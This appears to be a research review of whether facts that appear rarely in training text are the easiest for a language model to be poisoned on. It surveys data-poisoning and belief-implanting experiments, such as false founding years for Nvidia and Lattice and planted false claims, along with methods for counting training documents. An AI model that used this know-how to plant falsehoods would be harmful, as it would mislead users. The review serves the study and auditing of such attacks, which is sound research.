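# Knowledge sparsity as a predictor of where language models' beliefs are most manipulable

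## The question: does scarce training text make a belief easier to change?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and it learns facts in the process. Some facts appear in that text millions of times, while others appear once or never. Knowledge sparsity means that few training documents state a given fact. Sparsity is known to cause errors, and researchers have begun to test whether sparsely covered facts are also the easiest for an outsider to replace with false ones.

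In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) trained models on articles that were accurate except for one detail, such as giving Nvidia's founding year as 1990 instead of 1993. They compared well-known topics with obscure ones, using Google search volume and Wikipedia page views to tell them apart, and paired Nvidia with Lattice Semiconductor, a far less famous chip company. Many documents give the correct founding year for Nvidia, and far fewer give one for Lattice. If sparsity matters, the same number of false articles should therefore do more damage for Lattice. Consistent with this, 200 false samples raised the error rate by 53.6 percentage points on obscure topics and by 34.9 on well-known ones. Other experiments suggest the opposite, and it is not clear that the amount of text explains the difference.

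### What training leaves in the weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which correspond roughly to words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers that determine these probabilities are the model's weights, or parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in passage after passage. Each time, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable. The model stores the fact that Nvidia was founded in 1993 only as a tendency of the weights to make "1993" probable after certain words, not as an entry in a table. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) gives a fuller account of how language models work.

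Fine-tuning continues the same kind of adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of texts, usually to fit the model to a task or conversational style. Anyone who can slip documents into the training data at either stage can therefore shift the model's output about a fact.

Information can also reach an answer through the prompt, which is the text the model is given when it answers. The prompt may include a user's question, pasted documents or web pages fetched by a search tool (retrieval). Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* that supplying text at answer time does not change the weights, so it does not affect answers to other questions. A false web page can therefore affect a chatbot's answers only while the page is in the prompt, whereas a falsehood in the weights is present in every conversation.

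Some facts appear in training text far more often than others. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes information on the web as approximately following a power law, in which a small share of facts occurs very often and most occur rarely. Under Zipf's law, an idealised version of this pattern, a fact's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If the most common fact appeared a million times, the thousandth would appear about a thousand times and the hundred-thousandth about ten. The many facts far down this ranking form the long tail, which includes facts about rare diseases, the rules of lower courts and much of the history of places that came late to the web.

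Badhe and colleagues note that the literature has no agreed definition of the long tail. One common version starts by representing a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as France, capital, Paris. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering questions about rare facts, treats a question as long-tail when its subject appears less often than some threshold. Subject frequency can differ from fact frequency, the number of training documents that state the fact itself. Nvidia is famous, but the address of its first office presumably is not. The argument depends on fact frequency, which most studies have to estimate from a proxy.

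### What counts as a belief

A model's "belief" here means the answer it tends to give across differently worded questions. The term doesn't imply inner experience. Hase and colleagues defend it with an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said we might as well call a raccoon's informational state a belief, since the logic for predicting the animal's behaviour is the same whatever we call it. They prefer "belief" to "knowledge" because knowledge, on the traditional view, must also be true and justified.

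Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, turn preference into a number. For a question and a pair of answers, one true and one false, they compute

ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer, token by token. A positive value is a preference for the truth and a negative value a preference for the falsehood. If a model gave 1993 a probability of 0.6 and 1990 a probability of 0.2, ΔLL would be the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Were false training to swap the two probabilities, it would be −1.1. The measure picks up movement long before the answer itself flips, which is its main attraction. It covers only the two answers on the list, though, and a model that favours some third year will pass unnoticed. It also depends on the wording of the question.

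Rewording a question can change a model's answer. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) wrote 328 paraphrased query patterns for 38 relations and found that every model they tried was poor at giving the same answer to equivalent queries. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports a subtler version of the problem in 13 newer models. Rewording factual and mathematical questions changed overall accuracy only modestly, but on individual questions the models alternated between right and wrong answers, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%.

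So a single answer, right or wrong, does not establish whether a model holds a belief. The same models often got a question right in at least one of its wordings, so a wrong answer may reflect only the wording. If researchers ask about Lattice once before false training and once afterwards, they could record a "change" that rephrasing the question would have produced without any training.

### Four outcomes that look alike

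If a model gives the wrong founding year for Lattice, the error could have at least four causes. Studies of rare facts do not always distinguish between them.

The model may never have learned the year. In that case its weights do not favour the true year over other plausible ones under any wording, and this ignorance involves no manipulation. The model often then fabricates an answer by stating a definite year anyway. Badhe and colleagues describe this as the usual failure on long-tail questions, where a model makes a fluent false statement when it should express uncertainty. Ignorance and fabrication are separate outcomes because a model could lack the fact and decline to answer.

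A planted falsehood overwrites a belief only if the model preferred the true year before the manipulation and prefers the planted one after it. If the model never learned the true year, the falsehood fills a gap, which may be just as harmful to a user but doesn't show how firmly the model held a fact. Error rates obscure this distinction. Peng and colleagues sensibly subtract the error rate from before the attack, but their score counts every wrong answer, so a model that answers 1990 as instructed counts the same as one that has merely become confused.

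The remaining outcome is that the new answer overwrites the old one and lasts. To test for this, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a model with 70 billion parameters. They then checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim under pressure, and whether its internal activity on the claim resembled its activity on true statements. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), one related task was to write code for a smart oven. The pressure included a warning that the model had just been trained on something false, and a four-turn debate with a second model arguing for the truth.

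How a claim was planted made a large difference to whether it lasted. Models applied claims placed in the prompt to ordinary tasks but often abandoned them when challenged, whereas they mostly kept claims learned from training on thousands of synthetic documents. In one of the mixed cases, a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text asserting it. A change can last to different degrees, and a study that uses only direct questions will overstate how well it lasts.

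### The hypothesis and its rivals

The testable hypothesis is that, for equal effort by the manipulator, a lasting change in belief is more likely when the fact appears less often in the training text. Equal effort means the same method and the same number of false documents or statements. A lasting change means that a model that preferred the true answer beforehand now prefers the planted one, across rewordings and when challenged. Experiments need a separate count of facts the model never learned, because these will be most common among the rarest facts.

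The hypothesis fails if beliefs about facts that appear less often in the training text are no more likely to change lastingly than beliefs about common ones. It also fails if they are more likely to change, but the difference disappears when researchers compare facts that match on some other property. Frequency would then be a marker of vulnerability, not its cause. Auditors could still use frequency to decide where to look if the underlying property is harder to measure.

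There are reasons to expect scarce training text to make a belief easier to change. Badhe and colleagues explain that a fact's average effect on the weights during pretraining is proportional to how often it appears, so rare facts produce sparse and erratic adjustments that later text can undo. Peng and colleagues suggest two further mechanisms, redundancy and association. A frequent topic may be stored in several overlapping sets of weights, some of which survive an attack on the others. A famous company's links to many related concepts may also help the model recover the right answer from partial cues. Slocum and colleagues similarly expect that some planted claims only have to override obscure knowledge with little pretraining text behind it, but they did not count documents to test this.

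Churina and colleagues report the opposite pattern. They continued the pretraining of small models on mixtures of true and false statements, and answers about concrete, high-frequency facts changed most, while answers about specialised or time-bound facts stayed comparatively stable. I would not read this as a refutation, because the experiment used only 52 items, with questions such as the capital of France and the atomic number of gold, and included hardly any obscure facts. But it does count against the idea that more training text always makes a belief harder to change.

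Four other properties could explain a difference between Nvidia and Lattice, or hide one.

The plausibility of the falsehood is the best-supported predictor. Slocum and colleagues used the probability that the unmodified model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions to predict how well each of their 24 claims could be implanted. On most of their measures, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation (r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility were a weaker predictor. Plausibility and frequency are probably related, because a model with little text about Lattice will tend to spread its probability over many years, which gives any false year a higher starting probability. But a falsehood about a rarely discussed topic can still be implausible. Few people write about how Roman concrete repairs itself, for example, yet the claim that it does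 so by absorbing atmospheric methane conflicts with a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

Evidence on connectedness points against the hypothesis. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four models on false replacements for selected facts, then tested other facts nearby in a large graph. Among the facts that the models had answered correctly beforehand, those whose answers were highly connected entities, with many other facts pointing to them, flipped to wrong more often. The models were not trained to change these nearby facts, so the finding does not directly contradict Peng and colleagues. Connectedness here also describes the answer, not how often the fact appears in text. The fact that a small village lies in France may appear in only two documents, even though France is among the most connected entities. The finding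 is also limited to facts the models had answered correctly, which matters because in the much smaller models that Hase and colleagues studied, changing one belief mostly disturbed others that were already wrong.

Document counts may be useful even when a model's probabilities are available, because confidence alone does not show how easily a belief can be changed. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. They take the other statements the model does not reject and define a belief's stability as the fraction that leave support for it above a threshold when the model takes them as given. Across 12 models, confidence typically explained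 between 39% and 47% of the variation in stability, depending on the subject area. When they paired beliefs of equal confidence and had a simulated user disagree repeatedly, the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, although most of the individual differences were too uncertain to exclude zero.

Beliefs about the location of cities were more stable than beliefs about what drugs treat, with typical averages of 0.88 and 0.71. This would fit the sparsity hypothesis, but Dies and colleagues did not measure how much training text covered either subject, and they suggest that geographical beliefs may be more stable because geographical facts have a clearer structure. They also point out that a wrong belief can be very stable, so stability can make any existing answer hard to change, including a planted one.

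Evidence on model size is inconsistent. Peng and colleagues found that models of about 70 billion parameters resisted false training better than models of 7 or 8 billion. In the experiments of Churina and colleagues, the largest model, with only 7 billion parameters, gave planted answers most often, about 64% of the time. Dies and colleagues saw no consistent relation between size and stability. *PoisonBench* (Fu et al.) tested 22 models against a different kind of tampering, which alters the preference data that teach a model which of two responses is better. Larger models did not always resist it better, and the pattern varied between model families. Size is easy to control, because an experimenter can compare famous and obscure facts within the same model. Plausibility and connectedness vary from fact to fact, so a fair comparison of Nvidia with Lattice has to match the false claims on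 both.

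## Measuring how much a model has read about a topic

A fair comparison of Nvidia with Lattice also depends on knowing how many training documents give each company's founding year. Anyone can count these documents for models whose training text is public, such as OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The companies behind the leading commercial models keep their training text private, so researchers have to estimate how rare a fact is from how famous its topic is or from how the model behaves. These methods measure different things and can give widely different results for the same fact.

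### Searching the training text

The most direct method is to search the training text, or corpus, for a phrase and count the hits. Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so the search needs an index. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a kind called a suffix array. To build it, a program treats every position in the corpus as the start of a string that runs to the end of the corpus. It sorts these strings alphabetically and stores their starting positions in that order.

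Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, just as a dictionary groups all words beginning with "found". In the string "aabaca", four of the six suffixes begin with "a", and they come first in the sorted list. The program finds the two ends of the block by repeatedly halving the list, and the length of the block is the count. For a trillion tokens, finding each end takes about 40 halvings. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase. The indexes that Liu and colleagues built for four public corpora cover 5 trillion tokens.

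*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) indexes ten English corpora by word, as a search engine does. Its tool returns the number of documents that contain a phrase, so a page that repeats the phrase ten times counts once. Like infini-gram, it also accepts combined queries, such as documents containing both "Lattice Semiconductor" and "1983". But more than 60% of the documents in The Pile, a corpus used to train several open models, are duplicates, as are about half of those in RedPajama. A count of 1,000 may therefore come from 50 pages that each appear 20 times. That count is accurate for a model trained on every copy, but too high if the developer removed duplicates before training.

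A third tool, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), starts from the model's answer. It searches for the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, and keeps those that are long and unusual. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. The system covers 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds. When an OLMo model linked the Space Needle to the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found web pages with the same wording. Because it fetches at most ten documents per stretch, it is better for finding examples than for counting them. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is right.

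All three tools depend on exact wording. A search for "Lattice was founded in 1983" misses a page that has "the chipmaker, established in 1983", along with every page in Japanese. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this dependence on computer code by renaming variables and functions. Each new name interrupted the matching text. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

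Exact matching also counts pages whose authors mention a claim only to deny it. For example, an article debunking the idea that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon adds to the count for that idea. The surrounding text usually shows whether the writer is denying the claim. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a search system for FineWeb, a large web corpus, that takes lists of terms, such as keywords linked to misinformation, and returns a snippet around each hit. A person or a model still has to classify the snippets.

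### Counting entities instead of words

"Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal, and a page about the city may call it "the Queen City" or "his hometown". Adding aliases to a search finds more pages about the city but also more irrelevant ones. For example, "City of Light" is listed as a nickname for Buffalo, but most people who write it mean Paris. Entity linking deals with this by working out which person, place or thing each mention refers to and tagging the mention with a unique identifier.

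*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) identifies the entities mentioned throughout English Wikipedia by combining three sources. Hyperlinks added by human editors identify some mentions with near certainty. An entity-linking model compares the text around other mentions with descriptions of candidate entities. A third program groups phrases such as "the team" and "their" with the name they stand for. Each source gives a confidence score for each candidate. The resulting dataset contains about 400 million mentions of 7.3 million entities in 10.5 million chunks, the stretches of text a model processes separately in training. A researcher can then count the chunks that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, whatever words the chunks use for them.

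The team also trained 12 small models on this text and later tested how readily they accept false statements in a prompt. The order of the training text is recorded, so researchers can look up the steps at which a given entity appeared in each model's training.

To check the search results, Gottesman and colleagues had another language model judge whether each chunk mentioned the right entity. Even far down the list, at least 97% of the results from entity search were correct, compared with 84% for a case-sensitive search on the main name and 27% for a search that ignored capitalization and included aliases. They also checked 112 mentions by hand and found three errors. In one, the system had linked "March Ahead", the theme title of a Bangladeshi political movement, to a 1929 musical.

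On a set of questions about famous and obscure entities, the number of chunks containing both subject and answer tracked the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model better than page views or counts of either entity alone. The same was true of three models from other developers that had trained on much more than Wikipedia.

The main obstacle is scale. Labelling 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight high-end AI chips. At that rate, the same chips would need about 17 years to label the training data that OLMoTrace searches. Most of the web also lacks Wikipedia's carefully placed links, so labels there would probably be less accurate.

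### One obscure fact, three counts

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asks models what year Eliot, a town in York County, Maine, was founded. The answer is 1810. Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a large corpus covers this fact. The figures below are invented, but the researcher could get each count with the tools above.

Counting by entity gives the largest number. A plain search for "Eliot" would mostly find T. S. Eliot and George Eliot, so the researcher uses entity linking and finds 6,000 documents that mention the town. Most are about house sales, school sports or the weather rather than 1810.

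Next, the researcher counts documents that mention both the town and the year, and finds 80. Some mention both only by coincidence. For example, an estate agent may be describing a farmhouse from 1810, or a family historian may be writing about someone born in Eliot that year.

The researcher then reads all 80 documents and finds 12 that give 1810 as the founding year. A search for the exact sentence "Eliot was founded in 1810" might have found only one of these, since other authors write "incorporated" or "became a town". The pair count also missed some documents. For example, a 2010 newspaper article about the town's 200th anniversary supports the fact without containing the number 1810. If there are three such articles, the total is 15.

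The corpus therefore contains 6,000, 80 or 15 relevant documents, depending on the method. Eliot looks well covered by the first count, but its founding year is firmly in the long tail by the third. The third count is the fact frequency, and the second is its usual proxy because nobody can read every document.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, cite earlier work that found such pair counts to be quite an accurate stand-in. They also checked one source of error. Training often splits long documents into pieces, so a subject on the first page and an object on the last may never appear together. Counts within the pieces OLMo was trained on were about 94% of the whole-document counts, a small difference. Coincidental pairs are likely to be a bigger problem for years than for names, because the same year can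 appear in a document for many reasons.

### Popularity as a substitute

When the training text is private, researchers can measure an entity's fame instead. Peng and colleagues used how often people view the entity's Wikipedia page and how often they search for it on Google. Zhang and colleagues counted its connections in a knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as links between entities. These figures are easy to collect and available for any model.

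Page views and searches measure how often people look up a topic, which can differ from how much they write about it. The difference matters most when people become interested in a topic after a model is trained. Robert Prevost's page drew enormous attention when he became Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, but a model whose training text ended in 2024 had read comparatively little about him. A topic can also have a lot of text but few readers. In C4, another widely used web corpus, Google's patent site contributes more tokens than any other source, yet few of the inventions it describes have a popular Wikipedia page.

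Li tested several of these substitutes against the share of models that answered a question correctly. Across 557 questions based on Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, that share had a correlation of 0.50 with the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the entity. English page views had a higher correlation, 0.77, but Li had them for only 78 of the questions. Once the analysis included page views, the number of language editions added nothing. For 345 computer scientists, citation counts and a related measure of academic output together explained only about 35% of the variation. Because these tests measured what models know, they don't show how closely page views follow the number of training documents.

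All these measures also describe entities instead of single facts, and Li's results show that models can know some facts about an entity much better than others. For obscure entities, models correctly answered 30% of questions about names and 26% of questions about founding years. For prominent ones, the figures were 73% and 47%. Writers mention a famous bridge by name far more often than they mention when it opened.

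The type of entity matters too. Models did about 31 percentage points worse on the founding years of places than the number of language editions would predict, and about 20 points better on those of journals. Li's explanation is that a town's founding date tends to appear in one "History" section and not on pages about its weather, sports and transport, while citations keep repeating a journal's name alongside publication dates. Li calls the quantity that matters "effective mention frequency", which is fact frequency counting only documents that attach the fact to the right name. Li did not observe this frequency directly either.

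### Estimating rarity from the model itself

A trained model contains some trace of how often it met a term. As it processes a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. Merullo and colleagues took relations such as "plays the instrument" and fitted a single formula to each:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here, s is the model's representation of the subject, such as Miles Davis, and o is the representation from which it produces the answer, "trumpet". The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician. The researchers estimated both from eight examples and measured how often the formula gave the same answer as the model. They also used the formula to alter a subject's representation, and measured how often this changed the answer as intended, say from "trumpet" to "guitar".

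The second score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects of a relation appeared together in training. For an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, the score was reliably high once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times. For an OLMo model with 1 billion parameters, the threshold was about 4,000 times.

This suggests a way to estimate counts for a model whose weights are public but whose training text is not. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict counts from the scores for OLMo. They applied it to GPT-J, an older open model, and compared the estimates with the true counts from The Pile. For how often an object appeared, 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for estimates based on the model's answer probabilities and accuracy, and 31% for always guessing the average. The method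 was much weaker at estimating how often a subject and object appeared together, which matters more here. It beat guessing the average by 19 points on GPT-J, but by only one point when they trained it on GPT-J and applied it to OLMo. They describe the result as barely better than the baseline.

Individual estimates can be off by a factor of more than 200. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in the training data. The method estimated 5,826 from the question of who Prince William's mother was, and 131 from the same question about Prince Harry. For Boötes, the constellation that contains the star Arcturus, it estimated 974,550 when the true count was 2,817. A tenfold error is tolerable when sorting facts into very common and very rare, but a 200-fold error would put a fact in the wrong group.

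The estimate also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models. Li's test requires only the ability to ask the model questions. It consists of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Six reference models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, define the tiers. For example, a question belongs in the third tier if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh tier is for questions that none of the six answers correctly. Li drops the roughly 15% of candidate questions that a smaller model gets right and a larger one gets wrong. The capital of Norway is in the first tier, Eliot's founding year is in the fifth, and the country where Tadekho Hill lies (Canada) is in the seventh.

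The tiers depend on which models know a fact, so they reflect rarity only indirectly. They are also a poor basis for testing the sparsity hypothesis, because a study that defines rare facts as the ones models tend to get wrong will find that models know rare facts badly, whatever the training text contains. Mistakes in the answer key also distort the tiers. When Li corrected the answers to five seventh-tier questions, all five moved to the fifth tier, because models had been answering them correctly. A model that declines to answer also looks as though it had never read the fact. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

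Li had GPT-5 write candidate questions at specified levels of difficulty, but about 82% of them ended up in the two easiest tiers whatever the prompt asked for. Li concludes that a model cannot reliably write questions beyond the limits of its own knowledge. Someone who asks a chatbot for obscure facts about a field will therefore mostly get the better-known ones. For the harder tiers, Li drew on Wikidata and databases of computer science researchers.

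### Building a density map of one domain

A density map shows how much training text covers each part of a subject, which can help an auditor decide what to check. Building one for the history of towns in Maine, for example, takes seven steps, and each introduces its own kind of error.

1. List the facts, using an outside source such as Wikidata or a state archive. A list written by a model would leave out much of the long tail. Outside sources have gaps and mistakes too. When Li checked obscure Wikidata entries against the web, about 95% of founding years held up, but only 25% of company headquarters did. Facts that nobody has entered in a database will be missing from the map, and they may well be the sparsest of all.

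2. Choose a corpus. For an OLMo model, this is the actual training data. For a closed model, it has to be a public substitute. RedPajama, for example, is an imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA model. A substitute may lack licensed books or newspapers, and it may end months before or after the real training data did.

3. Deal with duplicates. Removing them understates what a model read if its developer left them in, and keeping them does the reverse. Where the developer's practice is unknown, it makes sense to record both counts.

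4. Find the entities. Entity linking separates the town of Eliot from the poet, but it will still miss some mentions and assign others to the wrong place. A handful of mistakes hardly affects a fact with 10,000 documents, whereas it can double or halve the count for a fact with five.

5. Count the pairs, preferably within the length of text that the model reads at once. This includes coincidences, such as the farmhouse from 1810, and misses statements that imply the object without naming it. It also misses documents in languages that the linking system does not cover, which for Maine might mean local histories in French.

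6. Read a sample of the documents for each fact and note how many state it, deny it or give a different answer. Multiplying the pair count by the share that state the fact gives an estimate of fact frequency. If 2,000 documents contain the pair and 15 of a random 100 state the fact, the estimate is 300, with a margin of error that runs from about 190 to 470. For a rare fact, it is better to read every document. Using a language model as the reader saves time but adds its mistakes to the count.

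7. Group the facts by topic and place them in bands, such as 1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100 and so on. The counts are too uncertain for finer distinctions. The danger at this stage is averaging. Portland's founding date may appear in thousands of documents, which would be enough to make the average for Maine's towns look healthy even if most of the others had fewer than ten. The median is a better summary, and the map should also show how many facts fall in the lowest band.

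## How repetition gets a fact into a model

Counting documents is useful only if the count affects what a model learns. Researchers have tested this by inserting invented facts into training text and by deleting documents that support real ones. Both kinds of experiment show that repetition matters, but their results differ on how much of a model's knowledge a simple count can explain.

### A gain and a loss at each encounter

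Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learns facts that could not have appeared in its earlier training text. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them into the training text of OLMo models partway through pretraining. In each training step, the model processes one batch of text, here about 4 million tokens, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights once. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either as identical copies or reworded each time. Others appeared only once. Ordinary training then continued for another 1,500 steps.

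The researchers tracked the probability that the model gave to the final words of test sentences. Each encounter with a passage raised this probability within a few steps, and it fell again as the model moved on to other text. The rise was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for sentences that combined several of its statements. The next encounter added to what remained of the earlier gains. On this account, a model learns a fact gradually, and the right answer becomes the model's most probable answer once enough small gains have built up.

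Forgetting is fast at first and then slows. The share of the gain that remained fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of steps since the last encounter grew tenfold. For reworded passages in a 7-billion-parameter model, that amount was about 21 percentage points, which gives approximately

share left after t steps = 1 − 0.21 × log₁₀ t

About 58% of the gain is left after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000 and 16% after 10,000. If this trend continues, the gain will be gone after just under 60,000 steps.

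Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to the right founding year for a company, each encounter doubles this probability, and each gain fades separately according to the formula. These assumptions are simplified, but they show why the interval between encounters matters.

If the fact appears every 1,000 steps, the first encounter raises the probability to 2%, and it falls to 1.3% before the second. The second encounter raises it to 2.6%, and it then falls to 1.6%. The low point keeps rising, to about 5% after ten encounters. After nearly 60, the oldest gains fade as fast as new ones arrive, and the low point levels off at about 32%.

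If the fact appears every 100,000 steps, the probability also rises to 2% at the first encounter, but it falls back to 1% long before the next one, so the gains don't accumulate. A run of 400,000 steps would include four encounters and a run ten times as long would include 40, but the longer run would bring the model no closer to learning the fact.

Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest interval between a fact's appearances at which gains can still build up. Its value is very uncertain. They followed forgetting for only 1,500 steps and extrapolated the rest, and their estimates for the 7-billion-parameter model range from about 17,000 to about 270,000 steps, depending on the training stage and the type of test sentence. At the upper end, gains would build up even for the fact that appears every 100,000 steps. They also expect the threshold to vary between facts,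 for example with the number of related facts in the training text. They did not check when a rising probability turns into a correct answer.

The experiment's other results are more reliable. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each encounter than the 1-billion-parameter model. Models that had trained on more text did not gain more per encounter, so extra training data seems to help mainly by repeating more facts often enough for the model to learn them. Identical copies of a passage produced a larger immediate gain than reworded ones, but that gain faded faster, and the two were about level after 2,000 steps.

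### From document counts to correct answers

In the earlier, founding study on real facts, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared the accuracy of trained models with the number of relevant documents in their training text. To count these documents, they ran entity linking over five corpora totalling 2.1 terabytes, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

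Accuracy rose steeply with this count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned the pair, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. Counts of documents that mention only Dante or only Florence also tracked accuracy overall. But these simpler counts had no relationship with accuracy among questions with fewer than five documents for the pair, which is the range where an auditor most needs a reliable measure.

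Language models struggle with questions about rare facts because of what they retained from training, not because the questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who had the relevant background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest related documents in the training data. GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern when the prompt included the right paragraph from Wikipedia.

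To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the C4 corpus. They then chose 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both entities from any one of these questions, and trained a new model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents. It hardly changed on questions that had lost few, because the original model had already got most of those wrong.

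This is good evidence that the documents teach the facts, but the deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the new model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. The researchers deleted all the documents for a question, so the experiment did not test what happens when a fact loses only half of them.

Kandpal and colleagues also compared their counts across the five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A question with many relevant documents in one corpus nearly always had many in the others. This supports using a public corpus to estimate which facts are rare in a closed model's training text. But most trivia questions concern facts that appear in 100 to 100,000 documents, and the correlation could be weaker for facts that appear in only a handful.

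The counts are probably too high. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million parameters, so the true number of exposures was known. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper suggests that learning looks slower in studies of real text partly because those studies count documents that mention the entity but not the fact.

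### Adding and removing documents during training

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made much smaller changes to the training text. They took saved copies of two OLMo 2 models from early in pretraining and looked for facts that each model first got right at the end of a stretch of training and kept getting right afterwards. They then replaced certain documents in that stretch with unrelated ones and repeated the training.

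When the researchers replaced the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, such as France and Paris, accuracy on these facts fell. But it stayed between 31 and 67 percentage points above the accuracy of a model that always guesses the most common answer for the relation, which suggests that the models were also learning the facts from other documents. Learning stopped only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object. This affected 17% to 44% of the documents in the stretch of training data, compared with less than 5% when they replaced only documents that mentioned both.

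They also moved relevant documents from the next stretch into an earlier one. This raised accuracy substantially, but the models still didn't learn some of the facts, all of which they had learned by the end of the next stretch in the original run. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in any of these experiments, so the documents mainly affected the facts they mentioned.

A model could learn a fact in several ways without the documents that mention the pair. It may have picked up part of the fact from earlier stretches of training, which the researchers left unchanged. It may also combine documents, such as one that places a museum in a certain district and another that places that district in Paris. The search looked for exact strings, so it would also have missed pages that use another name.

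Nadkarni and colleagues' results suggest that a pair count can understate how much support a fact has. Documents that mention only the subject or only the object might therefore be worth including in a density map, but they may do little for rare facts, since Kandpal and colleagues found that counting them did not help to predict accuracy on the rarest questions. Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether such documents help with rare facts, because they covered only the early part of training, when a model is likely to be learning mostly common facts.

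### How much repetition, and how varied

Storage space also limits what a model can learn. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured it by training small models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They expressed the amount stored in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. For a single detail, the calculation is essentially

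bits stored = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(1 / probability of the right value)

There are 200 possible birth cities, so knowing a person's birth city with certainty takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of 1 in 200 is only guessing and has stored nothing, while one that gives it a probability of a half has stored about 6.6 bits.

The sum of these amounts, divided by the number of parameters, was consistent across models of very different sizes. A model could store about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. One person's details come to about 48 bits, so a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of roughly 4 million people after 1,000 exposures, but only 2 million after 100. Li cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter for a similar type of model, so the exact limit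 may be revised.

An exposure is one encounter with a fact, and a single pass through the training text can include many exposures to the same fact.

Capacity only halved at 100 exposures when the models were trained only on useful biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk, the capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Even at 1,000 exposures with junk, capacity was 1.3 times lower than at 100 exposures without it. Rare facts therefore lose far more than common ones when they compete with other text, as they always do on the web. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold. The researchers compare this to starting each web page with its site's name, which would let a model learn which sites are worth remembering.

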